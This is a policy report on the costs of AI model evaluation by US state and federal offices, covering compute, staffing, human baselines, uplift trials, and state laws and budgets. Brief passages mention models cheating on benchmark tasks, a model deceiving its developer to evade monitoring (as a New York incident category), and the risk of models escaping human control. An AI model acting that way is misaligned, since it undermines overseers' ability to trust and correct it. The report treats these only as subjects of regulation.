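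Credits also give a developer some influence over how far a test goes. An office is most likely to need extra tokens when an early result looks worrying and it wants to try more attempts, longer runs and better tools. If it has to ask the developer for them, the developer can delay the inquiry without openly refusing. A law could deal with this by requiring developers to give a qualified tester a fixed amount of access to use as it sees fit. This would be reasonable for one tester or a few. But if a dozen states each claimed enough for the $3 million round, the developer would have to give away $36 million of tokens at list price for every model, mostly to answer the same questions.

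### What a state could afford

Any state could afford to test how public chatbots behave. Risky-Bench's 7,000 attempts cost no more than a few thousand dollars, and the few hundred conversations that would have helped Florida's case against OpenAI would have cost much less. The computing power for these tests is so cheap that centralising it would bring little benefit.

A state that chooses its models carefully can afford a round of short hacking or science tasks, which costs $20,000 to $150,000 per model. Testing 20 models a year would cost between $400,000 and $3 million. A large state could afford that, and a small one could test two or three models or join with its neighbours. Renting hardware to test an open-weight model for one or two weeks would cost perhaps $7,000 to $27,000, which would not much change what a state could afford.

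Long tests at the limit of what the best models can do cost $400,000 to $3 million per model, so testing 20 models would cost $8 million to $60 million a year. Few states would spend that on their own, and it would make little sense for several of them to buy the same runs. This is the one kind of testing where computing costs are a good reason for a federal centre, a joint body or a charge on developers. A single state might still pay for one such test if it had a particular reason to worry about a model.

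A state that can employ people able to write 100 good hacking tasks, find a strong setup and read thousands of transcripts can probably afford the tokens for most of the work.

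## What an expert evaluation office costs and how the bill falls on states

Expert staff are the main expense of an evaluation office. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the federal centre to have more money, published a detailed estimate for two versions of the centre. A limited version would cost $26 million a year and would run basic evaluations and set basic standards. An equipped version would cost $84 million a year and could do everything the administration has asked of the centre. A state office would face much the same fixed cost for the same work, because a model is no easier to test at the state level.

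### Inside the $84 million

IFP sorted the centre's assignments into four workstreams and estimated the cost of each. For the equipped centre, they total $52 million: $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government, $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the evaluations, and $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and international standards bodies. IFP then added leaders and support staff, at one for every six to ten technical employees, and 10% for overhead. It set contracts and grants at 10% of the combined cost of personnel and overhead, and computing at 8%.

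The total is therefore 1.18 times the base. An $84 million budget has a base of about $71 million, and 8% of that is $5.7 million for computing. The same method gives the rest of both budgets, and the number of employees is based on IFP's figure of about $350,000 each.

| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overhead | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
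| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26 million | $84 million |
| Approximate number of employees | 57 | 185 |

Staff account for 77% of the cost and computing for less than 7%. The published figures don't quite agree. The four workstreams, with one support employee for every six technical ones, add up to about $79 million, but IFP describes the total as "up to" $84 million. Computing costs between $5 million and $6 million under either total.

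The $350,000 is a federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. IFP uses this figure for every employee and acknowledges that it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. Since the multiplier already includes operating costs, the extra 10% for overhead may count some of them twice.

The 8% for computing is an assumption, and it looks low for the most demanding work. A round of long hacking tests costs $400,000 to $3 million per model, so $5.7 million would pay for 14 rounds at the lower price and not quite two at the higher. A centre that tested 20 models a year this thoroughly would need far more, unless developers supplied the tokens, as they sometimes do. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, twice what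 the government is investing in the lab, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Even if the American centre spent four times as much on computing as IFP assumes, staff would still take more than 60% of the budget.

IFP is arguing for more funding, and it made its estimates after talking to evaluation organisations, some of which might win contracts from a bigger centre. Its comparison that puts US spending on the centre at $850 million a year is weak because it scales up Britain's spending in proportion to the government's budget, and a test doesn't cost more when a larger government pays for it. The $84 million figure is easier to defend because it is close to what Britain spends.

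A state would not need everything in IFP's budget. About a quarter of the $52 million pays for bringing experts into federal agencies, spreading findings, working with industry and shaping international standards. If the limited centre divides its money in the same proportions, an office that only built and ran tests would cost about $19 million a year.

### What the staff do

Tests may need replacing sooner than IFP expects. IFP thinks a finished set will last for many years, so that a centre could move its engineers to other work after the first wave. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of software tasks, adding 73 to the original 170. It also removed 15 and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring contained errors or a model could easily cheat (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Within about a month, the best models could already do almost all of the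 new set, and METR had to design longer tasks (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). If other tests need replacing this quickly, building them is closer to a running cost than a one-off purchase.

Staff must also judge what the models produce, and expertise makes them faster and more accurate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had people mark attempts to fix real problems in METR's own software. The employees who maintained that software took an average of 3.5 minutes per attempt, compared with 8 minutes for outside contractors. The employees' scores correlated at about 0.9, and the contractors' at only 0.5 to 0.6. At those speeds, marking 3,000 attempts would take employees 175 hours and contractors 400. The tests that worry governments most would probably take longer to mark, because transcripts of long hacking attempts take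 longer to read than a few changes to a program.

#### Human baselines

Measuring how well people do on the same tasks takes many hours of skilled work. Kwa and colleagues' study used more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totalling 2,529 hours. METR recorded most of these people's screens and voices to prevent cheating. In a recruitment notice, *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, the 2,529 hours would have cost between $250,000 and $630,000, excluding the cost of recruiting people and checking their work.

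Some of that money pays for attempts that fail. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that people succeeded in 61% of their attempts at HCAST, one of METR's main sets of tasks, and that 79 of its 189 tasks had no successful attempt. Some failures had more to do with the pay than the task. Kwa and colleagues noticed that the bonuses they paid gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up, and move on to something more profitable.

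The choice of people matters as much as their number. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems in METR's own software as the employees who maintained it, so the same task may be rated as an hour's work if contractors are timed and five minutes' work if employees are.

Baselines are scarcest for long tasks. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. Three eight-hour attempts at each of the other 26 would cost only $62,000 to $156,000 at the advertised rates, so finding suitable people is probably a bigger obstacle than paying them. METR recruits mainly through its employees' professional networks, requires a degree from a leading university or more than three years' experience, and sets a qualifying task. A new state office would have no such network, but it could use another organisation's baselines, since human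 times on a task don't change when a new model comes out.

#### Trials with novices

The largest uplift study of novices in a physical laboratory shows how much work such trials take. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with some of their safeguards off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a biosafety laboratory, attempting tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus. Each had to work out which materials and equipment to use.

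The participants gave more than 22,000 hours. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, their wages alone would have come to about $450,000. The researchers also needed safety training, an ethics review, an advisory board that included national security experts, and assessors who did not know which group had produced each sample.

Despite all this, the main result was inconclusive. Only 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The researchers had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI models got further through most procedures. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated improvement was about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the time Hong and colleagues published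 in February 2026, developers had released stronger models.

A cheaper trial of the same general question gave a very different answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. An office that could afford only this kind of trial might conclude that amateurs had become dangerous, even though the laboratory trial alone might suggest they had not. The two trials measured different things, since someone who finds the right procedure on a screen can still contaminate the cells in the laboratory.

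It would make no sense for fifty states to run laboratory trials on the same models, but a second trial would have been valuable because the first left so much uncertainty.

### Competing for experts

Hiring is harder for a state than IFP's budget suggests. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* advertises a job building and testing autonomous AI systems. In December 2025, CAISI sought a scientist to design and check evaluations, in a posting titled *Apply on USAJobs*. States have few comparable posts, but their senior technical jobs give an idea of what they pay. CalHHS OTSI's *Strategic Technologies Leader* advertised one in California in 2026, at Information Technology Specialist III rank. The New York State Department of Financial Services advertised a more senior one at director level.

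| Employer and post | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, research engineer | $320,000 to $850,000 |
| New York, director-level technical post | $172,787 to $213,995 |
| CAISI, AI research scientist | $120,579 to $195,200 |
| California, Information Technology Specialist III | $114,084 to $152,880 |

California starts new state employees at the bottom of the salary range, so an evaluator earning Anthropic's lowest salary would take a pay cut of about 64% to move to this job. Anthropic also pays in shares. New York's figures show that a state can match or beat the federal range by creating a senior enough post, but it would have to do so for a whole team, not just the director.

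Some experts accept lower pay because they want to do the work. Transformer noted that the federal centre's staff in mid-2026 included Paul Christiano, who had led model alignment at OpenAI. Still, according to CAISI's notice, NIST advertised a job on the centre's Frontier Assessment team under a rule for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". IFP thinks the centre would have to pay senior researchers more than the ordinary federal maximum.

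A state might find recruiting easier now than these figures imply. At the end of September 2026, CAISSI's careers page listed all six of its teams as not hiring. The centre also requires American citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco. States can generally hire non-citizens for technical work, and many AI researchers are not American citizens. California has a further advantage because several developers are based there, so many of the people who might leave them are already in the state.

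These openings would help a few offices, but not fifty. Fifty limited offices would need about 2,850 employees, some 2,400 of them technical. METR has 27 technical staff, and the whole of UK AISI has a little over a hundred. The states would bid against one another for the same people, and most would probably fill their posts with staff who had never run an evaluation.

### What Britain spends

Britain's spending is a useful check on IFP's estimate because UK AISI already does most of what IFP wants from an equipped American centre. UK AISI's budget was £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and is planned at £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to DSIT (2025), the British science and technology department. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives as $161 million, or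 about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the £66 million is about $89 million and the £60 million about $80 million.

Published comparisons with the American centre differ because they use different budget figures. Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much funding, or $89 million against $15 million. The American figure combined $10 million from Congress with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That ratio leaves out the loan and compares $10 million with $80 million. If the new £120 million were spread evenly over the three years from 2027/28, Britain would spend about $134 million a year, and its lead would grow sharply on either measure unless Congress also spent more.

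Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT. It has more than three times as many staff as the American centre. In 2025/26 it spent up to $890,000 for each of its just over a hundred technical employees, well above the roughly $560,000 implied by IFP's equipped centre. Part of the difference is that UK AISI also awards research grants. The British figures suggest that IFP has not padded its budget.

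### The cost per resident

A fixed cost is higher per person in states with fewer residents. A $26 million office would cost each of California's roughly 39 million residents 67 cents a year, and each of Wyoming's roughly 590,000 residents $44. An equipped office would cost about $2 per Californian and $142 per Wyoming resident. The federal government could run an equipped centre for about 25 cents per American.

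If Wyoming spent 67 cents per resident, as California would, it would have about $390,000, enough for one technical employee by IFP's figures. One person can critically read developers' safety reports and any tests a larger office might publish, but cannot run a serious evaluation alone.

State salaries would lower the bill somewhat. If every employee earned California's starting salary and other costs fell in proportion, the limited office would cost about $15 million. This might well be a false economy if those salaries did not attract people who are good at elicitation.

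Hardly anyone proposes fifty limited state offices, which would together cost $1.3 billion a year, more than 15 times as much as one equipped federal centre. Three would cost $78 million a year, $6 million less than the equipped centre. If all the states shared that cost in proportion to population, Wyoming would pay about $135,000 a year.

With either fifty offices or three, only part of the total would be wasted, because only some of the work is duplicated. In IFP's equipped budget, developing evaluations and standards takes about 47% of the workstream funding. If that share also holds for the limited centre, each office would spend about $12 million a year on development. If fifty offices all developed the same tests, they would waste about $600 million a year, and three would waste about $25 million. The offices could avoid most of this waste by sharing one set of tests, without merging.

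### The value of a second look

Repeating a test can be useful because testers miss things. If each office, working independently, has a probability q of finding a particular flaw, the probability that at least one of n offices finds it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The value of q is lower for flaws that are harder to find.

| Limited offices | Annual cost | Flaw that each office finds 40% of the time | Flaw that each office finds 10% of the time |
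|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $26 million | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | $52 million | 64% | 19% |
| 3 | $78 million | 78% | 27% |
| 10 | $260 million | 99% | 65% |
| 50 | $1.3 billion | Almost 100% | 99% |

For the easier flaw, the second office adds 24 percentage points and the third adds 14, while the last 40 offices add almost nothing. For the harder flaw, even the tenth office is worth having if the flaw is dangerous enough. An advocate of many testers could fairly cite the last column, but there are cheaper ways to get many people to look for a flaw than setting up 50 government offices.

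The United States already benefits from British testing of American AI models. Transformer found that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by the American centre. The American centre may still have found some, since the developers may not have published everything it told them. Even so, at least some of the flaws UK AISI found might have gone unnoticed if only one government had been testing. With two governments already testing, a new state office would often be the third tester, and so would add less than if it were the second.

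#### Testers who think alike

The formula overstates the benefit when offices use the same methods, because they then tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each office finds 40% of flaws, and that for half of all flaws the offices either all find the flaw or all miss it, while for the other half their results are independent. Three offices would then find about 59% of flaws rather than 78%. The second and third offices together would add 19 points, half of what they would add if all their results were independent.

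Methods are already converging. In January 2026, METR reported that it had moved from its own testing software to Inspect, UK AISI's free software. When METR compared the two on five models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. METR estimated that o3 could complete 94-minute tasks half the time with the old software and 78-minute tasks with Inspect. The gap is small next to METR's margin of error, and METR attributes it partly to differences in prompting. Even so, the free software that makes a state office affordable also makes it less independent, because if every office had used only Inspect, none of them would have seen the higher scores.

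More testers also raise more false alarms. If each office has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a danger in a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with three offices and 92% with fifty. Somebody would have to check each report, and developers would soon have good reason to ignore the reports.

#### One large office or several small ones

$78 million could fund either three limited offices or one centre close to IFP's equipped version. If each limited office finds 40% of flaws, the centre must find at least 78% to do better than three independent offices, or 59% if the offices share as many blind spots as in the example above. A larger team can try more setups, employ specialists and run longer tests, so it may well reach 59%. The comparison is hard to settle because nobody has measured how the chance of finding a flaw rises with an office's budget.

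How useful independent offices are also depends on the risk. For biological and chemical weapons, three offices without secret knowledge are a poor substitute for one that has it. Independent offices are much more useful for hacking and the behaviour of public chatbots, where a state can hire most of the expertise it needs.

A second office can save money and keep some of its independence by borrowing the first office's tasks but doing its own elicitation and reading. As the Volkswagen case showed, a second office is most useful when it also tries something the first did not. If it used only borrowed tasks, it would miss any danger the first office never wrote a task for, so it would have to write at least a few of its own.

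On IFP's assumptions, a team of five that worked this way would cost about $2.3 million a year. It could specialise in one subject, such as attacks on hospitals, and look for what the national testers had missed. The team would cost six cents per resident in California but nearly $4 in Wyoming, so Wyoming would do better to help pay for a neighbouring state's team.

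## What state laws require and what states spend

No state law requires a state to test frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on these models, but all three leave testing to developers. State employees receive the developers' reports and pursue violations. In California, this work would cost about $2.8 million a year under the governor's budget proposal, roughly a ninth of the cost of a limited testing office. New York and Illinois will charge developers for the work.

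### Duties in California and New York

New York's amendments to its RAISE Act brought it closer to California's S.B. 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

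The table covers the main duties in California's final bill, as summarised in *SB 53* (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), and in the amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate).

| Duty | Who does the work | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Developer | Yes | Yes |
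| Publish a transparency report on each new model | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | Developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent threat to life | Developer | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
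| Register and pay a share of the state's costs | Developer | No | Yes |
| Set up channels for reports and review incidents | State | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Produce an annual report on incidents | State | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Recommend changes to the law | State | Department of Technology | New office |
| Seek penalties in court | State | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
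| Test models independently | Nobody | No duty | No duty |

Developers must run some tests, but each chooses its own. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and the company must then follow the framework. A company that committed to ten attempts at every hacking task would break the law if it made only one, but it could legally have committed to a single attempt from the start. Recognizing that one attempt is too few takes expertise, and neither law requires the state to employ anyone who has it.

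The states will probably receive few incident reports. In New York, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm also counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified on any of these grounds. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

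A state could learn more from the quarterly summaries, because they cover models that developers use internally, but they are also harder to assess. A summary might report a low risk that a model will escape human control, and the reader would have to work out how good the evidence was. Outside researchers can't do this for New York unless the state lets them see the summaries, which the act restricts to authorised personnel and exempts from the public records law.

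### How California's bill and its cost changed

California came closest to creating a technical regulator in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a frontier model, build in a way to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee compliance. Developers would still have done the testing, but the board would have needed people who could challenge their results, because a state can't enforce a ban on unreasonably risky models without some way of judging the risk.

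Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), he objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether anyone was using it in a risky setting. He then convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report shaped Wiener's next bill, S.B. 53, which did not include a board.

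The July 2025 version of the bill still required audits. From 2030, each large developer would have had to hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety protocol, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a short summary. Most of the state's costs would have come from the attorney general's Department of Justice, which would have handled incident reports, investigated violations and enforced the law. The department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight employees and outside consultants, and said it could not do the work without new money.

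The final version, amended on 5 September, did not require audits and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It redirected incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. The July version had required developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. The final version has them send summaries to the emergency office instead, so the state has to do reading that outside experts could otherwise have done for free.

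After these changes, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses repeated the Justice Department's old estimate, which included the cost of reviewing incident reports, and gave no estimate for the emergency office. The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September, a week after the amendments. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), the administration later explained that the amendments had come too late for the legislature's analysis to include the emergency office's costs.

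| | Estimate for the July 2025 bill | Governor's proposal for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Eight posts; $1.1 million, then $2 million a year | Eight posts; $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year |
| Office of Emergency Services | No estimate | Two posts; $618,000 a year |
| Annual cost after the first year | $2 million | About $2.7 million |

Although the bill became narrower, its expected cost rose by about a third. The Justice Department would no longer receive incident reports, but it still asked for the same eight posts. Enforcement and whistleblower complaints may well justify them, but the original estimate seems to have been rough, since the number did not change.

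These amounts are proposals, and the final amounts may differ. When the Senate subcommittee considered them on 5 March 2026, its staff recommended holding both items open for a later decision.

#### What the money would buy

The eight employees in the Justice Department's estimate were attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The two people at the emergency office would set up the channels for developers and the public to send in reports. That office also runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which could presumably help with a report about hacking. For a report about biological weapons or a model that deceives its developer, the state would probably have to rely on consultants.

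The whole proposal comes to $2.8 million, or about seven cents per Californian. The emergency office would get slightly less for frontier models than the $668,000 it would get to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations. On IFP's assumptions, a five-person testing team would cost $2.3 million a year, less than the whole proposal. California would still need the proposed lawyers to enforce the law, so adding the team would bring spending to roughly twice what the state already proposes.

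### CalCompute

S.B. 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, but for now it requires only a plan. A consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency is supposed to design the cluster, report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and then dissolve. The agency estimated that this work would cost $2.5 million, mostly for contractors, planning and project staff, but could not give the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations a breakdown.

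The CalCompute provisions, including those for planning, take effect only if the legislature appropriates funds for them. In December 2026, CalCompute is therefore at most a design in progress, and no state office can run a test on it. If the University of California eventually houses the cluster, the university will face operating costs that the committee called unknown but potentially significant. It may accept private donations to cover part of them.

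New York is well ahead in hardware. Its Empire AI consortium, a public-private partnership with more than $400 million in funding, launched its first phase in October 2024, according to *Hochul launches Empire AI initiative to drive groundbreaking research in New York* (2024). That sum is 160 times the estimated cost of planning CalCompute. The consortium's research covers subjects such as climate, health and food security, and the RAISE Act mentions the consortium only to exempt it from the act's requirements.

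Neither cluster matters much for occasional testing, since a state can rent chips when it needs them. A shared cluster would be more useful to university researchers who develop new evaluations, whose work a state could then use.

### New York's office and its charges

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, will administer it. Frontier models are only part of DIGIT's work. Hochul proposed it to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws generally, according to Ogletree Deakins' *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*.

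DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September: Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). As deputy director, Gilman will oversee the introduction of the law. The office opened its online portal for developers to register on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York has started with lawyers and a filing system, which makes sense for a law about disclosure.

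The act gives DIGIT wide freedom to expand its job. DIGIT can adopt rules as needed, with no deadline, and consider requiring more information from developers, such as an account of what happened after an incident. If a federal rule on reporting incidents is at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT can let developers follow that rule and send the state copies. This would spare developers some duplicate paperwork, but New York would still need staff to read the copies.

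#### Who pays

Large frontier developers must pay the department's operating expenses for administering the act, including indirect costs, in pro rata shares. The act sets no total or cap and doesn't define the shares, which could be equal or depend on something like revenue. If the work cost $3 million a year and five companies registered, equal shares would be $600,000 each, or 0.12% of the revenue of a company just large enough to qualify. A company that fails to register or pay cannot lawfully operate a frontier model in New York. It would still owe its share, and the office could fine it $1,000 for each day it failed to register.

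In principle, developers could pay for state testers in the same way. A five-person team would add about $460,000 to each of the five shares. But the charges are for administering the obligations in the act, and testing is not one of them. DIGIT could argue that it can't review an incident properly without checking some of the developer's claims on the model itself. That argument might justify a few targeted tests, but a regular testing programme would be much harder to justify, and a developer facing a larger bill would have a good reason to challenge it. The legislature could remove the doubt by giving DIGIT an explicit power to test.

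New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a sequel to the law, would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Developers would presumably pay the auditors, but the state would need more expertise to license them than to run a portal.

#### Sharing what New York receives

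Other states might benefit from New York's filings without building their own office. The act lets DIGIT share incident reports and risk summaries with other governmental bodies, and shared reports remain exempt from New York's public records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

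This would be cheap and would suit a small state that could afford one expert reader but not a reporting system. However, DIGIT decides what to share, and the act lets it consider trade secrets and security.

### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois went further than California and New York. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, S.B. 315, which made Illinois the third state to regulate large frontier developers and the first to require outside audits of them. Developers must file their first disclosure statements from January 2027, and the annual audits begin in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement that California dropped would have started two years later than Illinois's.

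The developer hires and pays the auditor. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. It gets access to whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

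The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, so a company that promised weak tests and ran them could pass. Audits should still catch a company that skips tests it promised to run. Without an audit, a state could discover this only through a whistleblower or an investigation.

State officials will learn less from the audit than the auditor will. The Senate's text requires the developer to give them a copy of the report, but the copy is redacted even when they ask for access. The federal draft of June 2026 would let attorneys general see more.

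Illinois will do much the same work as New York. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will receive the reports, review incidents with the attorney general, and produce an annual report from 2029. Developers will pay pro rata fees to cover the cost of administering the act, and the Senate's text lets the agency add any deficit from earlier years. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill does not set the fee, so the cost to developers depends on how ambitious the agency is. Penalties go to a fund that already receives money from the attorney general's consumer protection cases.

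### Limits on state budgets

Nearly every state has to balance its operating budget, while the federal government can borrow. When tax revenue falls, a state must usually cut spending, raise taxes or use its reserves, and a new office with few defenders is easy to cut. California is especially exposed because it depends heavily on income tax from high earners, whose incomes rise and fall with the stock market. A slump in technology shares could therefore shrink the state's oversight budget while developers are also looking for savings, perhaps in safety testing.

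Annual budgets are also poorly suited to testing costs, which are harder for a legislature to plan for than eight salaries. Measuring the hacking skills of one unexpected model could cost as much as $3 million, more than California's entire budget proposal for S.B. 53.

The money for S.B. 53 would come from California's General Fund, which also pays for schools, health care and prisons. The law would compete for money within the Justice Department, which expected to spend $34 million in 2025–26 defending the state against actions by the federal government, about 15 times its proposed budget for S.B. 53. The department would also have to defend S.B. 53 if the federal government challenged it in court.

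Penalty money is an unreliable alternative. California puts penalties from unfair competition cases into a fund for further consumer protection work, and the governor proposed using $1.2 million of it to enforce a separate AI transparency law. But the state lent $280 million from the fund to the General Fund over two years. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee reported that the consumer protection fund's balance would fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27, with repayment not due until around 2027–28. A large award against OpenAI might help refill the fund, but the state cannot rely on a lawsuit it could lose to pay for permanent staff.

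Fees are steadier, and California normally uses them to cover the cost of regulating an industry. S.B. 53 has none, which is a little surprising given how much money the largest developers have. But fee revenue can still fall short. California's fee on each gun sale brought in just over $43 million in 2020–21, when sales were high, but the state now expects about $32 million a year. Spending rose in the meantime, and the fund approached insolvency. Under the governor's budget, the General Fund would provide two-thirds of the firearms bureau's money in 2026–27.

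New York and Illinois have avoided the worst of this by charging for the cost of the work instead of for each sale. California funds its emergency telephone system in a similar way, dividing the authorised spending by the number of phone lines, up to 80 cents a month per line. Millions of people share that bill, but only a few companies will share the bill for frontier models. If one of five equal payers stopped operating in the state, the others would each owe 25% more for the same office.

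Federal preemption would also threaten the fees. New York charges developers fees to administer specific duties, so if Congress overrode those duties, the state would lose most of its legal basis for the fees. It would then have to use general tax revenue to pay any experts it had hired, or let them go.

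## How the federal centre has performed

If Congress overrode the states' duties, more of the work would fall to the federal centre. Congress has given the centre the same small sum each year for three years. The centre runs good tests and has access to the leading models. But in 2026 it had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about those models, and the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews.

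### Three years at $10 million

Congress gave the centre $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At IFP's figure of $350,000 per employee, that pays for about 28 people and leaves nothing for computing power. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and more than 20 other organisations wrote to House appropriators to ask for more. They noted that the centre's $10 million was part of the $1.85 billion NIST had received, which included $55 million for AI research and measurement.

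According to Transformer, the centre's $10 million loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. The loan adds $5 million a year for two years, after which the centre may have to repay some of it from a budget that has not grown.

Few people in the public debate seem to think the centre has enough resources. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", since people who can test models could easily earn more in industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The science committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, both favour an increase, but like Kratsios and OpenAI, they do not write the appropriations bills.

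In June, the House science committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. A House rule bars such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which Transformer reported was $20 million for the centre.

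Obernolte also offered, then withdrew, an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He admitted that nobody yet knows exactly how much money the centre needs. The $20 million would double its appropriation but is less than IFP's estimate for even a limited centre. Obernolte's $100 million is somewhat more than IFP's estimate for an equipped one.

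| Amount per year | What it is | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Continues at this rate under a stopgap law |
| $5 million | Half of the two-year technology loan | Temporary |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | Through committee, but only an authorization |
| About $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of the need | Amendment withdrawn |

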